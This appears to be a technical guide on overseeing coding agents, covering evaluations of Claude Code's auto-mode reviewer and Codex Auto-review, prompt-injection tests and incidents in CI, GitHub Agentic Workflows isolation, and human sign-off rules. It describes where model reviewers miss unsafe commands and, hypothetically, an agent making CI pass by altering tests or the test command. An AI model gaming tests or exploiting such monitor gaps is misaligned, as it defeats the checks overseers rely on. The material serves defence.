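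When Ji and colleagues counted only the actions that reached the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The unreviewed edits therefore account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two figures.

Most of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know who owns each job or branch. The agent gets that information from tool results, which auto mode hides from the reviewer. Without it, the reviewer seems to rely on how drastic a command looks. It paid more attention to commands that affected many targets than to a precise command against one wrong target, which looked routine.

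It was also stricter when the target was a production system, where it missed 74.7% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 34.8% of safe ones. Elsewhere, it missed 88.1% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 9.2% of safe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two measure different work. They also tested the version available in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. But two of their tasks closely resemble incidents that Anthropic used to show what auto mode should block. Auto mode let through 17 of 22 attempts to act on the wrong branches and 17 of 32 attempts to cancel the wrong jobs. A team that gives its agents vague clean-up jobs on shared systems can expect results closer to these than to the 17%.

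### When the command looks harmless

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the danger is in the program that a command starts. In each of 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, which also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. These are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they aren't comparable with a false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues also used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product customers receive.

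The design partly addresses this problem. Anthropic tells the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect, and if the agent wrote a script itself, the reviewer can find its contents in the earlier tool calls. But even if the agent has read a script that came with the project, the reviewer doesn't see the result.

Making the reviewer more suspicious doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues gave a reviewer the full conversation but no information about effects, so it couldn't tell dangerous tasks from their harmless counterparts. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm.

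Their own system, Caper, first tries each command in a copy of the environment, as Tether does. Caper then gives a model reviewer a short report of the effects, whereas Tether checks them against a policy. With Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8%, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. On SABER, harm fell to 6.7%.

One of the test cases resembles the payments migration. The user asks the agent to run a migration, but the project's migration command also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command because data was missing and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

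Caper added only about half a second to an allowed command, on top of the roughly three seconds that the review took. But it can restore only what is inside the copy, so it couldn't undo a change to a live database on another machine. The payments team would need to use a test copy of its database instead. Wu and colleagues built the benchmark with the hidden tools themselves and didn't test attackers who know how Caper works. A malicious program could do nothing harmful in the copy and cause damage later.

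### Tests against deliberate attacks

Unlike overeager agents, attackers try to deceive the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of such deception and reported the results itself.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which are better evidence because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the ones it knew. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

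Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with Codex in July 2026, running each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times:

| Agent | Successful attacks with a model reviewer | Successful attacks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack with no reviewer at all (right-hand column), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, although Anthropic presents the result as a success for auto mode. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison suggests that the Claude models were harder to mislead, at least by these attacks, but it is little help in judging which reviewer is better. The test also left out safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version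 of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Auto-review did better in OpenAI's own tests, denying 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved stealing secrets, uploads or running an attacker's code. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also included destructive deletions and altered data. OpenAI says most additional misses were not serious enough to block.

Someone who sets out to defeat the reviewer can find a way past it, even if every attack in a fixed test set failed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that a researcher named Rehberger published on 26 August 2026. It worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three and four of five runs. Rehberger warned that such small samples don't establish a general success rate.

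### What the companies advise, and the current defaults

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. They add that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox.

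Some customers set similar limits on automatic approval. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks every tool call when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic left auto mode off by default for enterprise customers in August 2026 but has since changed this. The defaults below for Claude Code date from late November 2026, and those for Codex from April:

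| Session | Who approves by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on any plan (version 2.1.283 or later) | The model reviewer |
| The same, in an organisation with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | The user |
| Claude Code started by a script or through Anthropic's development kit | Nobody. Calls that need approval fail unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. |
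| Codex | The user, when an action has to leave the sandbox. Auto-review is optional. |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, lists the same exceptions for Claude Code. OpenAI's April account doesn't give a separate default for enterprise customers.

Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation or choose another starting mode. A repository's own settings cannot turn auto mode on, so opening a stranger's project won't hand approvals to the reviewer. If Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

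Users can also keep auto mode and require an approval prompt for particular commands. This is safer than telling the agent "don't push until I've looked". The reviewer applies that instruction while it remains in the conversation, but Anthropic warns that the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

The payments team could prompt the engineer only for migrations and deployments, which would avoid most of the interruptions. Making the prompts rare wouldn't be enough to make them effective, since most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The engineer would be more likely to decide correctly if the prompt also showed what the migration had done to a test copy of the database.

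## Changes through version control and continuous integration

With version control, an agent can finish its work on a separate branch and people can then judge the result as a whole, instead of answering permission prompts for single commands while the agent waits.

A pull request shows the diff, a list of every line the change would add or remove. The diff is the same however the agent made its edits, so if a harmless-looking script deleted a source file, the deletion still appears. The team can refuse to merge the branch, or undo a merged change with a revert, which adds a new commit that restores the earlier text.

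Teams now receive a lot of agents' work as pull requests. By GitHub's own figures, more than 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting service in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (Free Press Journal, *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*).

Version control protects only the files in the repository. Like Claude Code's saved file copies, a revert can't restore data that a migration has deleted. It also can't recall an email or shut down a cloud server that the agent has started. If the agent pushes a password to a public branch, the team has to replace the password even after deleting the commit, because someone may already have copied the password.

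Some of these effects can happen before anyone merges anything, because opening a pull request usually starts CI.

### Why CI is a risky place for an agent

CI jobs often hold valuable credentials, such as the keys for publishing a package or deploying a service. GitHub runs these jobs in GitHub Actions, its own CI system. *Under the hood*, GitHub's March 2026 description of how it secures agents in Actions, explains that everything in an action shares one trust domain by default, so any process can read the keys that the others use. This is convenient for fixed scripts, but an agent in the same position could read the keys, interfere with MCP servers and contact any host.

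Strangers can also influence CI in public repositories, because many jobs start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or pull request, or posts a comment, and anyone can do so. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes an attack on 1 September in which someone planted shell commands in at least 83 posts across 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. The commands could run only where a workflow inserted the text of a post directly into shell code. Radware, the security company that found the posts, saw evidence of this in two cases.

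A careful author can avoid that mistake in an ordinary workflow. Avoiding it is harder with an agent, because the agent is meant to read the post and decide which commands to run.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that sells automated security testing. He attacked the agents that three vendors ran in their own repositories with the vendors' default or recommended settings, and obtained secrets from Anthropic's agent. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but he kept finding others. Meged blames the way separate decisions combined, with the harness approving a command because it looked safe and then publishing the output by default.

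### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the work

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside Actions for tasks such as sorting new issues or finding out why CI failed. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026 with a warning to use it "at your own risk", according to ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse any channels open to it.

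The author of a workflow writes a text file with settings at the top and instructions below. A simple one for the payments team might look like this:

```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
---
If the issue describes a fault in the retry code, fix it and add a test.
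```

The workflow starts when someone opens an issue. The agent can read the repository but not change it, and can reach only some basic infrastructure sites and Python's package registries. It may propose one pull request. The last line is the agent's prompt.

A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and pins each reusable component to an exact version, so the publisher can't substitute different code later. In strict mode, the default, it also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of allowed domains.

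The compiler also records a hash, a short fingerprint of the settings, which the workflow checks before it runs. This detects changes made after compilation. But anyone who can freely change the repository could weaken the settings and recompile the file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) acknowledges this and relies on branch protection and code review to prevent it.

### From an issue to a pull request

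Suppose a support worker opens an issue about timeouts in the payments repository and pastes in a customer's complaint. The workflow's first job checks whether the support worker's role allows them to start it. The job doesn't check who wrote the pasted text, so it would not stop a prompt injection in the complaint.

A second job cleans the text by neutralizing HTML tags, removing control characters, replacing links to unapproved sites and shortening very long posts. It also alters @mentions so that they don't notify anyone. These steps would not change a prompt injection written in plain English.

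The agent then runs in a container, where three programs outside the container control what it can reach:

- The firewall sends web traffic through a proxy that allows only the listed domains.
- The MCP gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials. The agent reads code and issues through GitHub's server, which is read-only here. In public repositories, the gateway by default withholds anything written by people who aren't owners, members or collaborators.
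- The model proxy holds the key for the model provider and adds it to the agent's requests, a case of the credential injection described earlier. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the container, so a malicious test script could presumably send requests to the model too. It still wouldn't obtain the key.

Keeping secrets out of the container was hard because a coding agent needs compilers and many other tools. Installing them again inside the container would have required opening the firewall to more sites, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the virtual machine's files, with empty folders covering selected paths. This protects secrets only if someone has covered every path that contains one.

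The agent edits the retry code in its own copy of the repository, runs the tests and asks to open a pull request. Nothing changes on GitHub yet. The tool it calls only records the request in a file, and the harness saves the agent's commits as a patch, a file that describes the changed lines. This is a staged write: the agent proposes a change, and a separate, more privileged step checks and applies it. (GitHub's "staged mode" is something else, a rehearsal in which the platform shows what it would have done and changes nothing.)

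Before the files leave the job, a program searches them for the exact values of known secrets and masks any it finds. It can miss a secret that the agent has rewritten in another form.

A detection job then gives the recorded requests, the patch and the original prompt to a model, which looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any of these, the run ends before anything reaches the repository. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the run also ends if the detection job breaks. But a workflow's author can turn the check off.

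By default, the detector uses the same model engine as the agent, so an injection that misled the agent may also mislead the detector. Authors can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners that search for passwords and insecure code.

Finally, a job with permission to write to the repository applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. The agent has already stopped by then, so it can influence this job only through the files it left behind. If someone has changed the same lines on the main branch in the meantime, the job bases the new branch on the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

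The job enforces limits that the agent can't change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives these defaults:

| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per run | 1 |
| Files changed in each | 100 |
| Size of the patch | 1,024 kilobytes |
| Status | Draft |
| Branch to merge into | Set by the workflow |
| Changes to protected files, such as CI definitions | Refused |

In a workflow that only comments on issues, the final job would have permission to write comments but not code. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, it could propose only the kinds of output that the workflow's author had listed.

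### Harm within the limits

These limits work well against harm that a program can count or recognise by type, such as an agent opening hundreds of pull requests, but they can't distinguish a good fix from a bad one. A single small pull request from the payments agent would pass every limit even if its retry code charged some customers twice. GitHub describes the remaining risk as output that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation, and recommends monitoring and regular review.

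Staged writes also do little to control what the agent reads. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* that an outsider could post an issue in a public repository and get an agent to disclose data from the same organisation's private repositories. The agent disclosed the data through an output that the workflow allowed. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for agents, but the leak needs only access to private material and permission to publish, the combination that Tallam warned about.

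The most direct remedy is to restrict a workflow's access to material that the readers of its published results are allowed to see. An agent that answers issues in a public repository would usually have access only to that repository. In March, GitHub said it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

### Repository rules for any agent

Agentic Workflows controls only the agents that run inside it. A developer may also run an agent on a laptop, where it pushes code with the developer's own login. Repository rules apply to both kinds of agent, because the hosting service enforces them whenever anyone pushes or merges.

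Teams normally make the main branch a protected branch, which can block direct pushes so that every change has to go through a pull request. They can also set required checks, which are CI jobs that must pass before anyone can merge. An agent can't turn these rules off unless it has an administrator's credentials, so companies should avoid running agents under administrators' accounts.

Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't start CI by default, so required checks on them can get stuck without a result. Someone has to start CI, or the team has to provide a separate token to trigger it.

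Only people with write access to a repository can start GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub doesn't pass it comments from anyone else. The agent can push to a single branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. CI doesn't run on its changes until a person with write access has looked at them and approved the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to the treatment of outside contributors to open-source projects.

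The button slows the work down because nobody knows whether the tests pass until someone presses it. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to remove this requirement. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or obtain its secrets. Because each repository's administrator can choose the setting, GitHub advises companies to tell administrators in advance which one they want.

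GitLab's flows depend more on roles. A flow has a composite identity, which lets it do only what both the user and a service account with the Developer role may do, according to GitLab's *Composite identity*. If merging into the main branch requires the higher Maintainer role, a flow can't merge there, even when a maintainer starts it. But the flow can reach any other project open to both the user and the service account, even if the user has never run it there.

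The two companies' rules differ in other ways:

| Question | GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | GitLab's flows |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the commits? | Copilot, with the person who asked as co-author | The service account |
| Can the person who asked approve the work? | Yes, but the approval doesn't count towards the required number | GitLab treats them as the author, to suit rules against approving one's own changes |
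| What happens when nobody starts the task? | The work counts as that of the person who set up the automation | A scheduled flow runs under a service account, and only that account's role limits it |

The last row matters most for unattended work. A scheduled GitLab flow isn't limited by a user's own permissions, so the company should give the service account a role and a set of projects chosen for that task. A scheduled Copilot task still can't run CI until a person approves it, unless an administrator has removed that requirement. The requirement also interrupts chains in which one automation opens an issue or pull request that starts another.

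Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's code review approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default.

GitLab reads the settings for its flows only from the default branch. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, the settings file can list identity tokens that let a flow log in to outside services. A reviewer who approves a change to this file may therefore be granting the agent new access.

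### When an agent can edit the pipeline

Suppose the payments agent is allowed to push to its own branch but not merge, and can edit the file that defines the CI pipeline. CI systems commonly read this file from the branch they are testing, so an edit would take effect as soon as CI ran, perhaps before anyone had read it. Even if reviewers later refused the merge, the edited pipeline could already have sent a deployment key to an outsider or deployed the branch.

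Agentic Workflows by default rejects any patch that touches the `.github` directory, which contains the pipeline definitions, or any other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. Even if a workflow's author lifts that restriction, changing a pipeline file requires a permission that the job's ordinary token cannot have.

The same protection covers instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and the files that list a project's packages. The payments agent tried to add a library, so its whole pull request would fail by default. With the `fallback-to-issue` setting in the example, the platform instead opens an issue so that a person can apply or reject the change.

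Another safeguard is to hold CI until somebody has read the diff, as GitHub does for Copilot. This lets the agent propose legitimate changes to the pipeline files, but it depends on the reader checking those files and noticing what a changed line would do.

A team can instead have CI take the workflow definition from the main branch, so that the agent's version has no effect until someone merges it. This is still dangerous if the trusted definition runs code from the agent's branch. GitHub's glossary calls one version of this mistake a "pwn request", in which a privileged workflow downloads and executes a stranger's code, so the stranger doesn't need to change the definition. GitHub classes it as a critical vulnerability.

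In almost every pipeline, the definition calls build scripts and tests that a coding agent has to be able to edit. Protecting the definition prevents the agent from adding a job or giving an existing job more permissions, but any code the agent writes in those scripts and tests can still use whatever the existing jobs can reach.

It is safest to assume that CI on an agent's branch runs the agent's code, no matter who wrote the workflow definition. Those jobs should have no deployment keys and only a read-only token, and each should run on a fresh machine so that nothing it leaves behind affects the next job. The keys belong in a separate deployment job that starts after the merge.

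Files passed between jobs should also be treated as untrusted. Meged found that when workflow stages share a workspace, files written by one Codex stage could become trusted input for the next. The deployment job should therefore rebuild the program from the merged code instead of reusing an earlier job's output.

Code merged into the main branch is still a risk under this arrangement, because it runs with the deployment job's keys and then in the live service. Only the checks and reviewers can keep harmful code out of that branch.

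### When an agent can edit its own tests

Required checks are useful only if the tests still check the intended behavior. Suppose an existing payments test simulates a timeout and checks that the customer is charged once. The agent's new retry code charges the customer twice, so the test fails. The agent could make CI pass by fixing the code, but it could also do so by changing the expected number of charges to two or marking the test as skipped.

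An agent may change a test without intending to deceive anyone. Tests do become outdated, and an agent that misunderstands the requirement may conclude that the test is wrong. Changing tests is also part of the job, since the workflow in the example requires a new one.

GitHub's default list of protected files doesn't include tests, so a team has to set up its own protection. There are several ways to do it:

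| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse changes to test files | The agent cannot weaken an existing test. | It cannot add tests or correct outdated ones either. |
| Run the main branch's tests on the agent's code | An edited test cannot hide a failure. | The old tests also fail when the team wanted the behaviour to change. |
| Require the test owner's approval | Nobody can merge an edited test without the owner's agreement. | The owner may approve without understanding the edit. |
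| Keep some tests where the agent cannot read them | The agent cannot write code to fit those particular tests. | It may still learn from repeated passes and failures. |

Agentic Workflows can enforce the first control with its `allowed-files` setting. If the list contains only the payments source folder, the final job rejects a patch that touches anything else. The less strict `excluded-files` setting drops changes to chosen files from the patch and keeps the rest. If the test files were excluded, CI would run the original tests on the new code, but the agent's new test would also be dropped. A team could avoid this by using two workflows, one that may change only the code and another that may change only the tests.

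For most teams, running the main branch's tests as an additional required check is probably the better choice. The agent can still propose changes to the tests, and a failure shows the reviewer which existing expectations the new code breaks. In the payments example, the check would show that a customer who used to be charged once is now charged twice. A person must be able to waive the check when a change in behaviour is deliberate, but the agent should not be able to.

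A team can require an owner's approval for changes to tests by listing the test folders in `CODEOWNERS`, a file that specifies the required reviewers for parts of a repository. The agent must not be able to edit that file, and Agentic Workflows protects it by default.

All of these controls also depend on protecting the pipeline definition. An agent that can edit it could leave every test untouched but replace the command that runs them with one that always succeeds, and the required check would still pass under the same name.

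Even tests that the agent can't change may give wrong results. They usually run in the same process as the code they test, so the code can behave differently when it detects a test, or interfere with the result. Both are harder when a separate job starts the service and checks it from outside, for example by counting the charges that reach a simulated card processor.

Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of, as Wang and Liu's example of the expired orders showed. If the payments agent writes both the retry code and the new test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A person should decide what result the test should check for, even if the agent writes the test.

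## Human sign-off for high-risk changes

Some changes should wait for human sign-off even after they pass every automated check. In a sign-off, a named person decides to let a specific change take effect and accepts the remaining risk. A sign-off covers a whole change, such as a migration or a deployment, whereas a permission prompt covers one command while the agent waits.

Few organisations have enough reviewers to give every agent's change this treatment, so they have to choose which changes need it.

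### What makes a change high-risk

The risk of a change depends on four properties:

- Consequence is the harm the change would do if it were wrong. Charging customers twice is worse than misplacing a button.
- Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the team could restore the previous state.
- Reach is how many customers and services a fault would affect before somebody stopped it.
- Uncertainty is how much the team still can't predict after looking at the evidence. A trial on a realistic copy of the database reduces it.

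A single property can be enough. Deleting the payments history is high-risk even if everybody knows exactly what the command will do.

A large change isn't necessarily high-risk. Renaming a function may touch 400 files, but the build fails if the agent misses one, and a revert takes minutes. A one-line edit to an access rule can expose every customer's records. Large changes are still worth splitting up, because hardly anyone reads 400 files carefully.

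An agent's own confidence is also a poor guide to when a change needs sign-off, because an agent can be quite certain that a live database is a test copy. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules for when an agent may take a consequential action. Under the contract, low confidence can reduce an agent's authority, but high confidence never replaces an independent check.

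The payments team might sort its changes like this:

| Change | Tier | Approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and comments | Routine | Automated checks only |
| Ordinary service code | Reviewed | One engineer who didn't request the work |
| Payment code | Owner | An owner of the payments code |
| Production deployment | Owner | The service's owner, for that exact build |
| Schema migration that only adds to the database | Owner | The database's owner |
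| Schema migration that removes or rewrites data | Two-person | The database's owner and someone from a department that relies on the data |
| Access rules | Two-person | The system's owner and a security engineer |
| Deletion of stored data | Two-person | The data's owner and a second person, after somebody has successfully restored a backup |

A change that matches several rows needs every approval those rows list, and splitting it into smaller pull requests shouldn't remove any of those approvals. The fix for the timeouts edits payment code, adds a column to the database and ends in a deployment, so it needs approval from three owners, although one person may hold more than one of those roles.

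### Whether AI authorship should be a trigger

The table applies the same criteria whether or not an agent wrote the change, but Amazon reportedly considered treating AI-assisted changes differently. In March 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report about a meeting that followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to that report, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

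Amazon published a statement that denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to the statement, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

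However, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. The published accounts leave it unclear whether Amazon ever adopted the senior sign-off rule, so it is unsafe to cite Amazon as requiring it.

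Press reports of internal documents describe a different measure. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as announcing temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that the measure covers roughly 335 systems, including ordering and payments. The extra care depends on which system a change affects, regardless of who or what wrote the change.

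That is probably the better trigger. By Amazon's account, an engineer took the action in the wiki incident, so a rule for AI-written code would have missed it. A rule for all AI-assisted work would cover too much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. If senior engineers had to approve nine in ten changes, they would have little time for other work, and the label would no longer help them find the dangerous changes.

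### Fixed triggers and learned risk scores

A fixed trigger, such as "any change to an access rule", is easy to explain and test, but it misses changes its author didn't foresee. For example, an edit to a shared date library that the payments code relies on won't trigger a rule that covers only the payments folder.

A risk score can combine many weak signs, including some that nobody would have thought to write a rule for, but good signs can cancel out a bad one. Zabolotnii cites an example from a vendor's documentation, in which software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. If a message is 85% likely to be a request for login details, and that probability has a weight of 0.45, it adds only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 to the sum, so the message gets through if nothing else about it looks wrong. Similarly, a small diff and passing tests could offset a migration's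 deletion of a column.

For signals that are either 0 or 1, Zabolotnii proves when a weighted sum behaves like a set of vetoes. If each signal has a positive weight wᵢ and the software refuses an action once the sum reaches a threshold τ, any single signal can stop the action only when

0 < τ ≤ min wᵢ

The vendor's weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower.

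Zabolotnii then applied both methods to 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 writes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed a person's review. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the vetoes. On a second set of cases, which another company's model wrote without access to the checks, both methods let through 35 of 79 bad writes, mostly because no detector flagged a problem, which a different way of combining the warning signs cannot fix.

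*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of risk scoring in production. It describes RADAR, which approves and merges some changes with no human reviewer. Meta built RADAR because monthly changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, with agents responsible for over 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

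RADAR's score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes cause an incident, reviewers would look at 100 changes and find 6 of the 10. The other 4 would be among the 900 unflagged changes. This is a much better use of reviewers' time than picking changes at random, but it doesn't show that any particular unflagged change is safe.

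Meta sets a different default threshold for each source of changes:

| Source of the change | Changes that can skip prior human review |
|---|---|
| A person | The 5% with the lowest scores |
| An automated source without an established record | The lowest 20% |
| An approved automated task with a good record | The lowest 50% |
| A fixed transformation that staff approved in advance | All, without a score |

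The defaults are stricter for people than for trusted automation, the reverse of the rule Amazon denied. This makes sense for Meta's automated tasks, which are narrow and repetitive, such as removing unused code. A task stays trusted only if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its work. A general coding agent that does something different each time has no comparable record.

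The score is one of several checks. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews. A model then checks whether every part of the change belongs to a list of safe types, and its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10. A change that shows any sign of risk goes to a person.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta reports that these changes were reverted at one-third the rate of others and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Neither figure shows that removing the reviewer was harmless, because RADAR selects changes that look unlikely to cause incidents. Those changes would have had a better record than the rest even if a person had read each one.

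Meta also relaxed one threshold from the lowest 25% of scores to the lowest 50%, and RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they give only one pair of safety figures for the whole period, so safety before and after the threshold moved can't be compared. They report that the median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. They also claim that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literal because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

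A score like Meta's predicts how often things go wrong, but a rare fault in an access rule may do more harm than many common ones elsewhere. The payments team could therefore let a score move a change up a tier but never down. For example, a high score on a change to the shared date library would bring in an owner, but a low score on a deletion would not lower its tier.

### When an approval counts

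Approval of a high-risk change is meaningful only if the approver has the authority to accept the risk, can judge the evidence, and has seen the version that will run. A record that someone pressed an approval button doesn't show whether these conditions were met.

The approver should be a named individual who didn't request the work. The requester wants the task finished and may not notice a misunderstanding behind their own request. Independent authority matters more than the number of approvers. Wang and Liu point out that when several code owners answer to one person who has the final say, their approvals amount to one source of authority. A compliance office is a separate source if nobody can normally waive its agreement.

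Evidence has to suit the person who reads it. A database owner who receives a 600-line diff and the agent's assurance that it is safe can do little except trust the agent. A useful request for the payments migration would contain:

- the exact script and the commit it belongs to
- what the script did to a recent copy of the database, including any lost rows and how long it locked the payments table
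- how to undo it, and the result of trying that on the copy
- what nobody has tested, such as the migration's behaviour under peak traffic

CI should produce the measurements, because a summary of them written by the agent may repeat the mistake the owner is supposed to catch.

The approval also has to apply only to the version the approver saw. Suppose the database owner approves the migration, and the agent then pushes a small correction because a test has failed. If the platform attaches the approval to the whole pull request, the approval now covers a script the owner never read. The platform can prevent this by attaching the approval to the commit's hash. Git calculates the hash from the commit's contents and history, so the correction produces a different hash and the earlier approval no longer applies.

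Zabolotnii's contract goes further than the commit by tying an approval to the versions of the context, rules, inputs and output that the reviewer saw. A change in any of them before the action cancels the approval. This matters for a migration because a script that was harmless when approved can become destructive if another team starts using the column before it runs.

The drawback is that trivial edits also void approvals. An agent that keeps pushing small improvements can make an owner approve the same migration five times, and the owner will probably stop reading the changes. The agent should finish, and the automated checks should pass, before anyone asks for a sign-off.

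Under the contract, an empty reviewer field means that the review is pending or that nobody is available, never that someone has approved the change. If no qualified person responds by the deadline, the agent has to wait in a safe state or stop. When the company requests a review, it also has to check that someone can respond in time, because a reviewer on the rota with 200 requests already queued offers little oversight. An approval remains valid after the reviewer goes off duty.

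In RADAR, by contrast, an approved change from an automated source merges after a set time unless a person rejects it. That is defensible for removing unused code, but not for anything in the owner or two-person tiers.

Zabolotnii tested the contract's rules on 18 purpose-written scenarios. The full version gave the intended result in all of them. A version that kept old approvals after the context or policy had changed was right in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available was right in 16. In another test, on 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract matched every label assigned by two model judges, but so did a separate program with the same features. Companies may therefore get the benefit by carefully configuring an existing platform, without adopting a new framework. All of this evidence is synthetic, and the merge test never reached the case where an action is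 put on hold because no reviewer is available.

Waiting for a reviewer can itself do damage. If the payments service is down at 3 a.m. and its owner is asleep, the company loses sales every minute that a fix waits for approval. The company should name a deputy for each owner and define an emergency procedure that the agent can't invoke. Under this procedure, the engineer on call can approve a change alone, the platform records the approval, and the owner reviews the change the next morning.

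### How platforms enforce sign-off

Code owners enforce approval when a change merges. A `CODEOWNERS` file for the shop might contain:

```
/payments/             @shop/payments-team
/payments/migrations/  @shop/database-owners
/access-rules/         @shop/security
```

If the protected branch requires approval from code owners, a pull request that edits both the retry code and a migration needs approval from someone on the payments team and one of the database owners. GitHub takes each file's owners from the last matching line in CODEOWNERS, so a pull request that edits only the migration doesn't need the payments team's approval. Listing both teams on one line doesn't require approval from both, because approval from either team is enough. The two-person tier therefore needs another rule, such as a required check that counts approvals from each team.

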